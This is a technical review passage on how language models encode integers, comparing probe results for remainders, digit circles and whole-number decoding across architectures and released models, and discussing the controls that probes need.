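The upper limit is (T − 1) · λ_max/λ_min times the lower one. In a 12-layer LSTM trained on text, λ_max/λ_min was 8,569, so for T = 10 the limits differ by a factor of about 77,000. This LSTM had more power at the harmonics of 10 than a Transformer trained on the same text, but its Fisher's ratio was about a hundred times smaller.

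### When there is no power at all

The theorem also covers the case where P_T is 0. All the class means are then equal, and Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can classify n mod T above chance.

This is correct for the probes researchers normally fit. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from embeddings, proves that the class means are equal exactly when no linear predictor achieves a lower loss than a constant one, for any convex loss. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class mean, so if the means all coincide, the predictor can do no better than if every integer had the same vector. Cross-entropy is convex, so a fully fitted logistic regression gives every integer the same probabilities. Its accuracy is no better than chance when the remainders are equally common.

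Accuracy itself is not a convex loss, because a mistake counts the same whether the integer lies just over the line or far beyond it. A linear threshold chosen in some other way can therefore beat chance:

| | Vectors | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Even integers 0, 2, 4 | −1, −1, 2 | 0 |
| Odd integers 1, 3, 5 | 1, 1, −2 | 0 |

The power at period 2 is 0, but labeling every value below 0 as even is correct for four of the six integers. The circle for n mod 10 also has no power at period 2, yet a straight line classifies six of its ten points correctly as even or odd.

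He, Li and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for medical image embeddings in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. When the classes have equal means, some linear scores can still be informative even though a fully fitted logistic probe outputs a constant. They add that this holds for the data used in the fit but not necessarily for new data.

When the class means are equal, a probe can score below chance on held-out integers. A probe fitted on 0 to 3 in the table learns that −1 means even and 1 means odd, and makes no mistakes on those four integers. It then wrongly labels 4 odd and 5 even. Because the means are equal overall, an opposite difference in the rest must balance any difference between the classes in the fitted part. A kappa slightly below zero is therefore unsurprising when the vectors contain no linear information about a remainder.

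### The same text, different architectures

Fu and colleagues trained their models on about 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The LSTM had 232 million parameters, fewer than the other models. All the models used the same embedding table to represent the input and to score possible next tokens.

Besides a Transformer and an LSTM, they trained two newer recurrent networks, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. Like the LSTM, these carry a memory from one token to the next, but they update it by a linear rule. For comparison, they also used two older methods, word2vec and PPMI (positive pointwise mutual information), the second of which computes vectors from co-occurrence counts.

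AdamW is a version of Adam with weight decay, and Muon is a newer optimiser for weight matrices. Even in the Muon runs, AdamW updated the embedding table, so Muon could affect the integer vectors only indirectly.

| Model | Kappa for n mod 10, Muon | Kappa for n mod 10, AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM, 12 layers | – | near 0 |
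| LSTM, 12 layers, with residual connections | – | 39% |

Word2vec reached 29.3% and PPMI 27.1%. All of these models had Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and the LSTM's were even more prominent than the Transformer's. Some of the smaller differences in kappa may not mean much. For example, the gap between the optimisers for Mamba-2 is about 31 of the 1,000 number tokens.

A four-layer version of the LSTM did no better, so depth alone doesn't explain its failure. Recurrence in general doesn't explain it either, because Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are also recurrent. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised the LSTM's kappa for evenness from near 0 to 85% and lowered λ_max/λ_min from 8,569 to 1,048. One possible reason is that they give the integer's vector a direct path through the network, so that training can adjust it more precisely.

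In the Transformer, power and probe accuracy rose together smoothly during training, so someone who studied only that model could easily conclude that the two measure the same thing.

The Transformer trained with Muon had these scores for other remainders:

| Remainder | Kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| n mod 2 | 96.1% | 98% |
| n mod 4 | 34.9% | 51% |
| n mod 5 | 63.5% | 71% |
| n mod 10 | 85.4% | 87% |

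Kappa was near 0 for 3, 7 and 9. It was higher for 4, but evenness explains nearly all of that score. A probe that detected only whether n is even could narrow the four possible remainders to two, and picking between those at random gives 50% accuracy and a kappa of 33%.

The score of 63.5% for 5 understates how much information the embeddings contain about n mod 5. The last digit of n determines n mod 5, so reducing the mod 10 probe's answers modulo 5 would give at least 87% accuracy, compared with 71% for the direct probe. The direct probe has only five weight vectors, and each has to cover numbers with two different last digits, such as 2 and 7, whose embeddings may lie far apart.

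### The same architecture, altered text

To find out which features of the text make remainders readable, Fu and colleagues altered the Transformer's training in four ways.

- **Swap Numbers** leaves the words in place but replaces each text's numbers with an unbroken run of numbers from elsewhere in the collection. Numbers still follow each other naturally, but they no longer fit the words around them.
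- **Isolate-k** leaves the text unchanged but divides it into segments with at most k number tokens each. The model can't look from one segment into another.
- **Context length** cuts the text into separate windows of a fixed number of tokens. With a length of 2, the model can only predict the second token of each pair from the first.
- **Unigram Replace** swaps every number for a random one, drawn with the same frequencies as in the original text. Only the frequencies survive.

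| Training | Kappa for n mod 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% |
| Isolate-8 | 77.2% |
| Context length 64 | 72.0% |
| Isolate-2 | 53.0% |
| Context length 8 | 51.7% |
| Context length 4 | 47.4% |
| Isolate-1 | 45.0% |
| Context length 2 | 40.6% |
| Swap Numbers | 28.8% |
| Unigram Replace | chance |

The Fourier spectra hardly changed in any of these experiments. Unigram Replace shows most clearly why a peak is weak evidence, because the model could learn only how common each number was, and its vectors still had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

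Number frequencies are periodic, presumably because writers favour round numbers such as 50 and 200. Since the embedding table is also used to score the next token, the vectors of common numbers must produce higher scores, which is enough to create the same pattern in the table. But a number's frequency poorly predicts its last digit, because frequency also depends on the number's size and many particular uses. Numbers with the same last digit can therefore have very different frequencies. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled the frequency spectrum, and Fu and colleagues suggest that its vectors encoded little else about numbers.

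Under Swap Numbers, the probe's score fell from 85.4% to 28.8%, or from about 869 correct answers to about 359. Much of the information about last digits must therefore come from the words near a number. Some remains without those words, so the order of the numbers also carries some of it.

Isolate-1 tests the opposite case, in which each number has words around it but no other number. The Transformer's kappa was 85.9% on evenness, not far below the original 96.1%, but only 45.0% on n mod 10. It still did better than word2vec, which could learn from neighbouring numbers as well as words.

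Fu and colleagues attribute the rise from Isolate-1 to Isolate-8 to interaction between numbers. This is plausible, but the two experiments don't fully separate the effect of other numbers from that of more text. Segments with more numbers also contain more words, and longer context windows contain more numbers. Some of the interactions that Isolate-1 blocks are also between parts of a single number, since numbers above 999 take up several tokens and Isolate-1 separates those tokens.

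### Learning remainders from addition

Models can also learn readable remainders without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch only on addition problems, and the results depended on whether each number fit into one token.

With numbers of up to nine digits, the model had to add them in chunks of three. Each chunk of the answer is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

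where a and b are the matching chunks of the two numbers and the carry is 0 or 1. For example, 700 + 600 gives the chunk 300 and carries 1. The model thus has to work out a remainder for every chunk, and because it scores its answers with the embedding table, training pushes the vectors to reflect these remainders. With both optimisers, kappa was nearly perfect for 2, 5 and 10, all of which divide 1,000.

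The numbers had up to three digits and the sums were at most 999, so every number was a single token and no sum wrapped round. A model working modulo 1,111 would get the same answers, so nothing in the task favours periods of 2, 5 or 10. Training with Muon produced Fourier peaks at unrelated frequencies, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, one run learned to add unseen pairs after a long delay and another never did.

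### Two LSTMs with opposite results

The near-zero scores of the text-trained LSTM seem to conflict with the results of Ryskina and Knight, whose OEIS-trained LSTM gave 93% accuracy on evenness, or a kappa of 86%. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Ryskina and Knight | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | about 13 million integers from OEIS, read 40 times | about 10 billion tokens of web text, read once |
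| Layers | 2 | 12 or 4 |
| Size of each hidden layer | 200 | 1,024 |
| Optimiser | probably plain gradient descent | AdamW |
| Integers for fitting the probe | 1 to 1000 | nine-tenths of 0 to 999 |
| Integers for testing it | 1001 to 2000 | the remaining tenth |

The test split is an unlikely explanation. Extending a pattern to larger numbers is usually harder than filling gaps in a range, and the probe succeeded at the harder task with the OEIS vectors. The text-trained vectors have enough components for a probe to fit chance patterns, but the Transformer's vectors have just as many, and the probe identified evenness from them almost perfectly.

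The data probably matter more. In OEIS, an integer's neighbours are all integers, and many sequences are entirely even, entirely odd or alternating. Most neighbours in web text are words, which are less directly linked to evenness. But the text can't be the whole explanation, because the LSTM with residual connections learned evenness from it.

This makes the number of layers a likely cause. If integer vectors are hard to train through a stack of LSTM layers without residual connections, two layers might still work where four fail. Training a two-layer LSTM on the web text and a 12-layer one on OEIS, with the same optimiser and probe, would separate the effect of depth from that of the data.

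## Which remainders pretrained language models encode

The models in these controlled experiments were small and were trained on only about 10 billion tokens. Fu and colleagues also ran their remainder probe on the embedding tables of eight released models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The larger models encode some remainders that the small ones do not.

### Eight released models

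The table gives Cohen's kappa in percent for each remainder. "Integers" is the number of integers from 0 to 999 that have their own token in the model. The columns start with the divisors for which the last digit determines the remainder, followed by 4 and 8, the multiples of 3, and 7.

| Model | Parameters | Integers | 2 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
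| GPT-2 | 124M | 819 | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 64.5 | 36.9 | −3.5 | 9.6 | −6.9 | −9.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 819 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 77.6 | 32.0 | −10.4 | 4.0 | −8.7 | −12.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3B | 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 29.9 | 34.3 | 35.2 | −2.9 | −7.1 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8B | 877 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 49.5 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2B | 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 53.6 | 73.7 | 60.6 | −1.1 | −10.1 |
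| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7B | 999 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 41.4 | 48.5 | 53.4 | 3.3 | −8.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 1,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 10.5 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 92.0 | 84.4 |

The last digit of a number determines its remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, and every model scores at least 98 on all three. Model size is not the main reason for these high scores, since GPT-2 scores 99.9 for n mod 10, while the Transformer that Fu and colleagues trained themselves, which has more than twice as many parameters, reached only 85.4.

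The scores for n mod 3 vary most. Fu and colleagues observe that remainders for 3, 7 and 9 become readable in larger or newer models, but the trend is inconsistent. Mamba-2.8B scores 99.4 for n mod 3, while Falcon-Mamba-7B, a larger recurrent network from the same family, scores 48.5.

Llama-3-8B's score of 99.8 on n mod 3 means that its vectors encode the remainder more directly than by storing each digit separately. If they stored only the separate digits, the average vectors for the three remainders would be nearly the same, and a fitted linear probe would stay near chance. This is because the three remainders are about equally common among the integers below 1000 that share a digit in a given position. For example, of the 100 that end in 4, 33 or 34 leave each remainder.

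For n mod 7, only DeepSeek-V3 scores well above chance. Its kappa of 84.4 corresponds to an accuracy of 87%.

### Powers of two

Part of a score can come from a smaller remainder. If a probe knows n mod a, where a divides m, and guesses the rest of n mod m at random, its accuracy is a/m and its kappa is

κ = (a − 1) / (m − 1)

With evenness alone, this gives the 33% for n mod 4 mentioned earlier. Knowing n mod 4 gives 43% for n mod 8.

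All eight models score far above 33 for n mod 4. This remainder depends on the last digit and on whether the tens digit is even, and a linear probe can't combine the two if the vectors store the digits separately. Consider four integers:

| Integer | n mod 4 |
|---|---|
| 24 | 0 |
| 36 | 0 |
| 26 | 2 |
| 34 | 2 |

With separate digits, the probe's score for "remainder 0 rather than 2" is the sum of a contribution from the tens digit and one from the last digit. The pair 24 and 36 has the same tens digits and last digits as the pair 26 and 34, so both pairs have the same total score. Classifying all four numbers correctly would require a positive total for the first pair and a negative total for the second, so the probe must get at least one wrong. Counting all such sets of four from 0 to 999 shows that its accuracy can be at most 80%, or a kappa of 73%.

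The three Llama models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and DeepSeek-V3 all exceed this limit, so their vectors must contain information about the last two digits jointly, such as a component that repeats every four integers.

The remainder after division by 8 also depends on whether the hundreds digit is even. For example, 216 is a multiple of 8 but 116 is not. Apart from DeepSeek-V3, the models score between 29.9 and 54.5, so the best of them does slightly better than choosing at random between the two remainders consistent with n mod 4. DeepSeek-V3 scores 95.4, which corresponds to an accuracy of 96%.

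Fu and colleagues did not test whether the vectors identify the powers of two themselves, of which there are only ten below 1000.

### Why some scores are below zero

Llama-3-8B's kappa of −10.2 for n mod 7 means that the probe classified about 55 of the 1,000 integers correctly, while random guessing would get about 143 right. A shortfall this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

As in the earlier example with equal class means, cross-validation can push accuracy below chance because the probe is fitted without the test integers. Suppose half of 1,000 integers are even, but the 100 test integers include 54 even ones. Then only 446 of the 900 training integers are even, so a probe that ignores the vectors and always gives the more common training answer will output "odd" and get 46 of the test integers right.

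The effect can be stronger when integers with similar digits have similar vectors. There are 27 integers that differ from 345 in exactly one digit, such as 344, 395 and 745. None of them has the same remainder as 345 on division by 7, because the differing digits would have to be 7 apart. Averaged over all integers from 000 to 999, 6.7% of these neighbours share the remainder, compared with 14.3% of all integers. A probe that copied the label of a random neighbour would have a kappa of −9%. This is a crude model of a linear probe, but the three Llama models have similar scores, between −7.1% and −10.2%. For division by 3 and 9, the same calculation gives −10%, and GPT-2 XL scores −10.4% and −8.7%.

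This effect may also lower scores above zero. Llama-3-8B's vectors encode n mod 3 almost perfectly, which should be enough for a kappa of 25% on n mod 9, but the direct probe reaches only 10.5%. Similarly, GPT-2 scores 9.6% on n mod 6, although knowing whether n is even should be enough for 20%. A low score for a composite divisor therefore doesn't mean the vectors lack the remainders for its factors.

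### Numbers that take several tokens

Fu and colleagues also tested numbers up to 999,999, which the tokenizers split into two or three tokens. No single row of the embedding table represents such a number, so they fitted the probe to the vector that the model computes for the last token at a middle layer (its hidden state). The table again gives kappa in percent.

| Model | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 7 |
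|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.1 | −1.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.7 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 88.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 92.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 92.1 | −0.5 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 2.7 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | −0.4 |

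Fu and colleagues consider numbers split into several tokens a harder test, because the last token doesn't determine the whole number and the model has to carry information from the earlier ones. This reason applies less to most remainders in the table. The Llama 3 tokenizer splits 371250 into 371 and 250, and the second token alone determines the remainders for 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000. Llama's high scores for six-digit numbers could therefore depend only on the last token. GPT-2's scores are better evidence that information moves between tokens, because its tokenizer lacks 181 of the integers below 1,000 and often has to split numbers less evenly.

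The remainder for 7 does require the whole number. Since 1,000 is one less than a multiple of 7, n mod 7 can be found by subtracting the first three digits from the last three and taking the remainder. For 371250, this is 250 − 371 = −121, which leaves 5. All seven models are near chance, unsurprisingly, since none of them encodes n mod 7 well even for single tokens. Testing n mod 3 in Llama-3-8B or n mod 7 in DeepSeek-V3 would be more informative, because there the embedding table contains the remainder of each part and the model would only have to combine them.

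### Digits on circles

The remainders all the models encode are those the last decimal digit determines. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) tested more directly whether models represent numbers digit by digit. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each number from 1 to 2000 as text and recorded the hidden state for the number's last token at every layer. Mistral's tokenizer, unlike Llama's, gives every digit its own token.

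For each digit position, Levy and Geva fitted a circular probe. This is a linear map P from the hidden state h to two numbers, chosen by least squares so that

P h ≈ (cos(2πd/b), sin(2πd/b))

where d is the digit and b is the base, as on the remainder circles above. If the probe's output for the tens digit of 375 lies at 245 degrees, dividing by the 36 degrees between neighbouring digits gives 6.8, and the nearest digit is 7. Levy and Geva fitted the probes on 1,800 random numbers and tested them on the other 200. They counted a number as correct only if every digit was right.

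| Base | Llama, average | Llama, best layer | Mistral, average | Mistral, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The averages leave out the earliest layers, where the model has not yet combined the tokens of longer numbers. The scores for the best layer are biased slightly upward, because Levy and Geva chose that layer using the same 200 numbers they tested it on.

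Some bases are harder than others. Numbers up to 2000 have as many as eleven binary digits, so a probe that read each digit with 85% accuracy would get all eleven right only about 17% of the time. In base 1,000, neighbouring digits are 0.36 degrees apart, so even a small error in the angle gives the wrong digit. Bases 7 and 12 are fairer to compare with base 10, because they also need at most four digits. Their accuracy still averages below 0.1, compared with more than 0.9 for base 10.

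The result for Llama is more surprising than the one for Mistral because Llama's tokenizer turns 512 into a single symbol that doesn't show its digits. The model has to learn the digits from how numbers are used in its training text. The probes also work to some extent on numbers written as words, with 68.6% accuracy at Llama's best layer on "zero" to "fifty", which were not used to fit them.

The models' mistakes are consistent with this. When Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B sums of seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of errors affected only one digit of the answer. Levy and Geva also tested which of two numbers Llama would pick as larger when the two differed in a single digit. It was right 94% of the time when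 the last digit differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If it relied on a noisy estimate of overall size, it should have done much better on the hundreds than on the other digits.

Levy and Geva suggest that storing digits separately protects a number against noise. If the model stores the size of 120, a 1% error turns it into about 121, but if it stores each digit as an angle, a 1% error in each angle leaves all the digits unchanged. Digits in any base would have this advantage, and Levy and Geva presume the model uses base 10 because its training text does.

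In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the same preference for base 10 even where another period would be more natural. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?" They then fitted circular probes to ordinary addition problems for every period from 1 to 150, and could reliably recover only the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

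Applying these probes to the other questions revealed the same base-10 circles at the layer where the model combines its two inputs. The model seems to compute 6 + 8 = 14 first and convert 14 to February later. It is also surprisingly bad at explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 and 24. So although weekdays are common in text and the model represents their names on a circle, it has not learned a reliable way to calculate modulo 7.

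### Changing the base

If the periods come from how people write numbers, a different base should produce different periods. Fu and colleagues tested this by training new models on six-digit addition in three bases.

| Base | Remainders that the probe reads |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | none |

The scores for the listed remainders were perfect. In base 16, the Fourier peaks were at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance.

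Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Addition modulo 10 splits into independent additions modulo 2 and modulo 5, and addition modulo 15 splits into additions modulo 3 and modulo 5. Addition modulo 16 doesn't split this way because 16 = 2⁴, so they argue that the model gains little from learning any smaller remainder.

This doesn't fully explain the failure in base 16. The last digit in base 16 is n mod 16, which determines whether n is even, just as the last digit does in base 10. A sum is even exactly when both numbers are even or both are odd, so a model could learn to predict whether the sum is even without learning the rest of the problem.

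Their own results in base 10 raise the same difficulty. When the tokenizer divides numbers into three-digit chunks, the model has to add modulo 1,000. The theorem splits this into addition modulo 8 and addition modulo 125, and neither splits further. n mod 8 determines whether n is even, just as n mod 16 does, but the probes read evenness almost perfectly from those models.

Training in more bases would test the explanation. If it is right, base 9 should fail like base 16, while base 12 should produce readable remainders for 3, 4 and 12. One would also need to check that each model had learned to add, since there would be no reason to expect a model that can't add to encode any remainders.

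The tokenizer also affects which remainders a model learns. For six-digit addition in base 10, Fu and colleagues compared a tokenizer that splits numbers into three-digit chunks with one that keeps most six-digit numbers whole. Only the model with three-digit chunks learned remainders for 2, 5 and 10. This supports their earlier finding that models learn remainders when they have to add in chunks, but the second tokenizer also has up to a million number tokens instead of a thousand. Each token's vector therefore gets far fewer updates, which could by itself prevent the model from learning much about any number.

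Fu and colleagues also fitted circular probes for the last digit to the models from their earlier addition experiments. The probes reached 84% accuracy on the nine-digit model and 11% on the single-token model, compared with 10% by chance.

### What this means for primality

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fitted a primality probe to a language model's number vectors or hidden states and reported its accuracy on held-out integers. The closest is *The Geometric Price of Discrete Logic* (2026), which compares how Alibaba's Qwen2.5 arranges numbers in tasks of different difficulty. In the task involving primes, the clusters were weaker and more fragmented, which the paper attributes to primes being sparse and non-linear. It doesn't measure how well primes could be recognised from the representations.

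Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features researchers extract from language models, lists one in Google's Gemma-2-2B with the description "whether a given number is a prime number". GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, wrote that description. It is a guess that still needs testing, because the page lists no text that activates the feature, and the tokens the feature promotes most are a semicolon and fragments such as "es" and "ni".

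The remainder scores give an estimate of how accurate a primality probe could be if it relied only on small divisors. GPT-2's vectors encode remainders for 2 and 5 but not 3 or 7, so a probe on them should score close to the 83.2% baseline on the integers from 0 to 999. Llama-3-8B's vectors also encode remainders for 3, so a probe could reach the 89.6% calculated earlier. For DeepSeek-V3, a probe that perfectly detected divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7 could reach 93.2%, although the model's vectors encode n mod 7 less reliably than the other remainders.

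The probe for n mod 7 in Llama-3-8B must have missed most multiples of 7, since there are 143 of them from 0 to 999 and it classified only about 55 integers of any kind correctly. Primality requires only detecting these multiples, not telling the other remainders apart. A probe fitted only to divisibility by 7 might still do better.

Fu and colleagues tested the released models' embedding tables only for divisors up to 10, so we don't know whether DeepSeek-V3 also encodes divisibility by numbers such as 11 or 13. If a primality probe scored well above 93% on its vectors, the model might have learned divisibility by these numbers, or it might have learned which numbers people call prime, since there are only 168 primes below 1000 and lists of them are easy to find on the web. Learning primes from text in this way would be the same kind of leakage as in the OEIS data.

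Larger numbers would make memorising such lists harder, but they would also make small divisors much less useful. Only 7.8% of the integers up to a million are prime. Even among those not divisible by any prime up to 29, slightly fewer than half are prime. A probe that used only divisibility, and not size, would therefore have to detect divisibility by all eleven primes up to 31 before it could beat always answering "not prime". The probes could not recover even the remainder modulo 7 from the hidden states of the seven models tested at this range.

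## Reading the whole integer from its vector, and the controls a probe needs

A probe for remainders tests one property at a time. If a probe could recover the integer itself from its vector, every property of that integer would follow.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, tried to read whole integers from the hidden states of two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B. They gave the models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits and fitted a linear regression to predict log₂ n from the hidden state. The predictions correlated closely with the true values, but fewer than half were within 1% of them, and a probe with a hidden layer did no better. An error of 1% on 347 is more than 3, which is too large to determine whether the number is odd or even.

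Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues argue in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) that the vectors represent numbers precisely and that earlier probes had the wrong form.

### Four ways to decode an integer

Kadlčík and colleagues probed the embedding tables of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. These models all have a token for every integer from 0 to 999. An ordinary classifier with a separate output for each integer would fail because each table has only one vector per integer. If the vector for 42 is in the test set, the classifier has no example of that class to train on.

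They compared four probes that can output integers missing from the fit:

| Probe | Formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a · e(n) + b | the nearest integer |
| Logarithmic | exp(a · e(n) + b) − 1 | the nearest integer |
| Binary | score(i) = (V b(i)) · (W e(n)) | the i with the highest score |
| Sinusoidal | score(i) = (V s(i)) · (W e(n)) | the i with the highest score |

In the last two, i ranges over the candidates from 0 to 999. The code b(i) lists the binary digits of i, and s(i) lists sines and cosines of i at many fixed frequencies. The matrix W compresses the embedding to 100 numbers, and V maps the code into the same space. Fitting adjusts only V and W. Since the code for 42 is fixed before fitting, the probe can score 42 even if its vector was not in the training data.

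Suppose the fitted matrices pick out circles with periods 10, 100 and 1,000. The score of candidate i is then

cos(2π(n − i)/10) + cos(2π(n − i)/100) + cos(2π(n − i)/1000)

For n = 347, the candidate 347 scores 3. The candidates 348 and 357 both score 2.807, and no wrong candidate scores above 2.81. The short period separates 347 from 348, and the longer periods separate it from 357 and 447.

Kadlčík and colleagues divided the integers into 20 parts and tested their probes on each part after fitting them on the others. Their sinusoidal probe was nearly perfect on most models and consistently beat the other three probes. On Llama-3.2-1B it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. They present this as evidence against Zhu and colleagues' claim that models encode numbers linearly. But the sinusoidal probe is also linear, since each candidate's score is a weighted sum of the vector's components. The results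 instead contradict the narrower idea that a single direction records the exact value.

For Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors have 2,048 components, W alone contains about 200,000 of the probe's adjustable weights, and fewer than 1,000 integers are available to fit them. Kadlčík and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on random vectors, and on the real vectors after randomly reassigning them to integers. Accuracy was 0 in both cases. This shows that the probe needs vectors arranged in a way that matches the order of the integers, and that its sinusoidal form and the vectors' overall distribution aren't enough to produce correct answers.

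The sinusoidal probe did poorly only on OLMo 2 32B, whose vectors show little of the wave-like pattern found in the other models. Yet this model got just 0.05% of addition problems wrong, a lower error rate than any of the smaller OLMo 2 models. It must distinguish the integers in some other way, so the probe scored low more because it is designed for a wave-like pattern than because the vectors lack the information.

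### Repairing four tokens

Kadlčík and colleagues then tested whether the four integers that the probe misread in Llama-3.2-1B also cause arithmetic errors. They froze the probe and used gradient descent to adjust only those integers' vectors so that the probe would decode them correctly. The model's error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions with one of the four as an input or the answer, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications.

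The experiment is small, as they acknowledge. A useful comparison would move the same vectors equally far in random directions.

The model's errors before the repair give mixed evidence on whether badly decoded vectors cause wrong answers. In the main addition test, both inputs lay between 1 and 499, so 4 was the only misread integer that could occur as an input. It occurred in 0.4% of the problems, but in 4.6% of those the model got wrong. In the subtraction test, 4, 977 and 999 could all occur. They appeared in 0.6% of the problems and in only 0.4% of those the model got wrong, so this test shows no sign that badly decoded vectors cause errors.

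### When a lookup table does the number theory

With a near-perfect decoder, it is easy to build a near-perfect primality probe by decoding the integer and looking it up in a list of the 168 primes below 1000. For Llama-3.2-1B, this probe would make at most four mistakes. The vector only identifies the integer, and the information about primality comes from the list. The same method would work just as well for the number of letters in an integer's English name, or for randomly assigned labels.

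The table also defeats the purpose of held-out testing because it already contains the labels of the test integers, which an ordinary probe has to predict from the labels of other integers.

In the same model, information can be present in the vectors but hard to read with a linear probe. Since the decoder recovers 996 of the 1,000 integers, the vectors contain n mod 3 and n mod 7 almost completely. But the direct linear probes that Fu and colleagues fitted to Llama-3.2-1B reached only 56% accuracy on n mod 3 and did worse than chance on n mod 7. Both the decoder and the direct probes compute weighted sums, but the decoder uses them to pick the best of 1,000 candidates, which can then be grouped by remainder. A linear probe with seven outputs has to pick the remainder directly, without that intermediate step.

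Longer numbers show a similar gap. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter sinusoidal probe, in which every feature is one sine wave with a learned frequency, and applied it to numbers in news articles. The probe used the hidden state of a number's last token in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and recovered the preceding chunk with 99% accuracy. For a six-digit number, that chunk and the last token give the whole number and therefore n mod 7, which Fu and colleagues' linear probe could not read from Llama's hidden states. The two studies used different texts, so the comparison is approximate.

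Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turn this into a general argument. They define what a representation R reveals about a property T as the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known. For integers, H(T | R) = 0 whenever all the vectors differ. For primality on 0 to 999, the mutual information is then 0.65 bits. It is also 0.65 bits for random vectors and for the written digits. Mutual information therefore can't show that training put anything about primes into the vectors. A linear probe can, because it measures how easily one can extract the property.

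### How much a linear probe can memorise

Linear probes can also memorise. Suppose d + 1 points in d dimensions are in general position, which here means that no point is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. Then a linear classifier can separate them under any labelling. To see why, give each point x a target y of +1 or −1 and solve

w · x + b = y

for all the points at once. There are d + 1 unknowns, namely the d weights in w and the offset b, and d + 1 independent equations, so a solution always exists. With fewer points there are usually many solutions. In the plane, for example, a straight line can separate three points that don't lie on a line in all eight possible ways.

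Llama-3-8B's vectors have 4,096 components, so a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labels for its 1,000 number tokens. GPT-2 has 819 number tokens and 768 components, but ten-fold cross-validation leaves about 737 integers for each fit, so a probe can fit any labels for those too. Ryskina and Knight's LSTM vectors probably have only 200 components. By a formula Thomas Cover published in 1965, a linear classifier in 200 dimensions can separate half of all labellings of 402 points, but practically none of the labellings of 1,000 points.

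A probe's accuracy on its training data can be misleading. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) probed language models for the outputs of various tasks. Of 591 probes that scored at least 95% on their training data, 426 fell below 50% on test data.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had an even more extreme case, with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples. The study scored its probe only on examples left out of the fit, and chose the penalty on large weights by cross-validating again within each training set. It then shuffled the labels 200 times, repeating the whole procedure each time to get the distribution of scores for meaningless labels.

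### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe memorises. They probed ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word a random label from the same set of 45 and used that label wherever the word occurred. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

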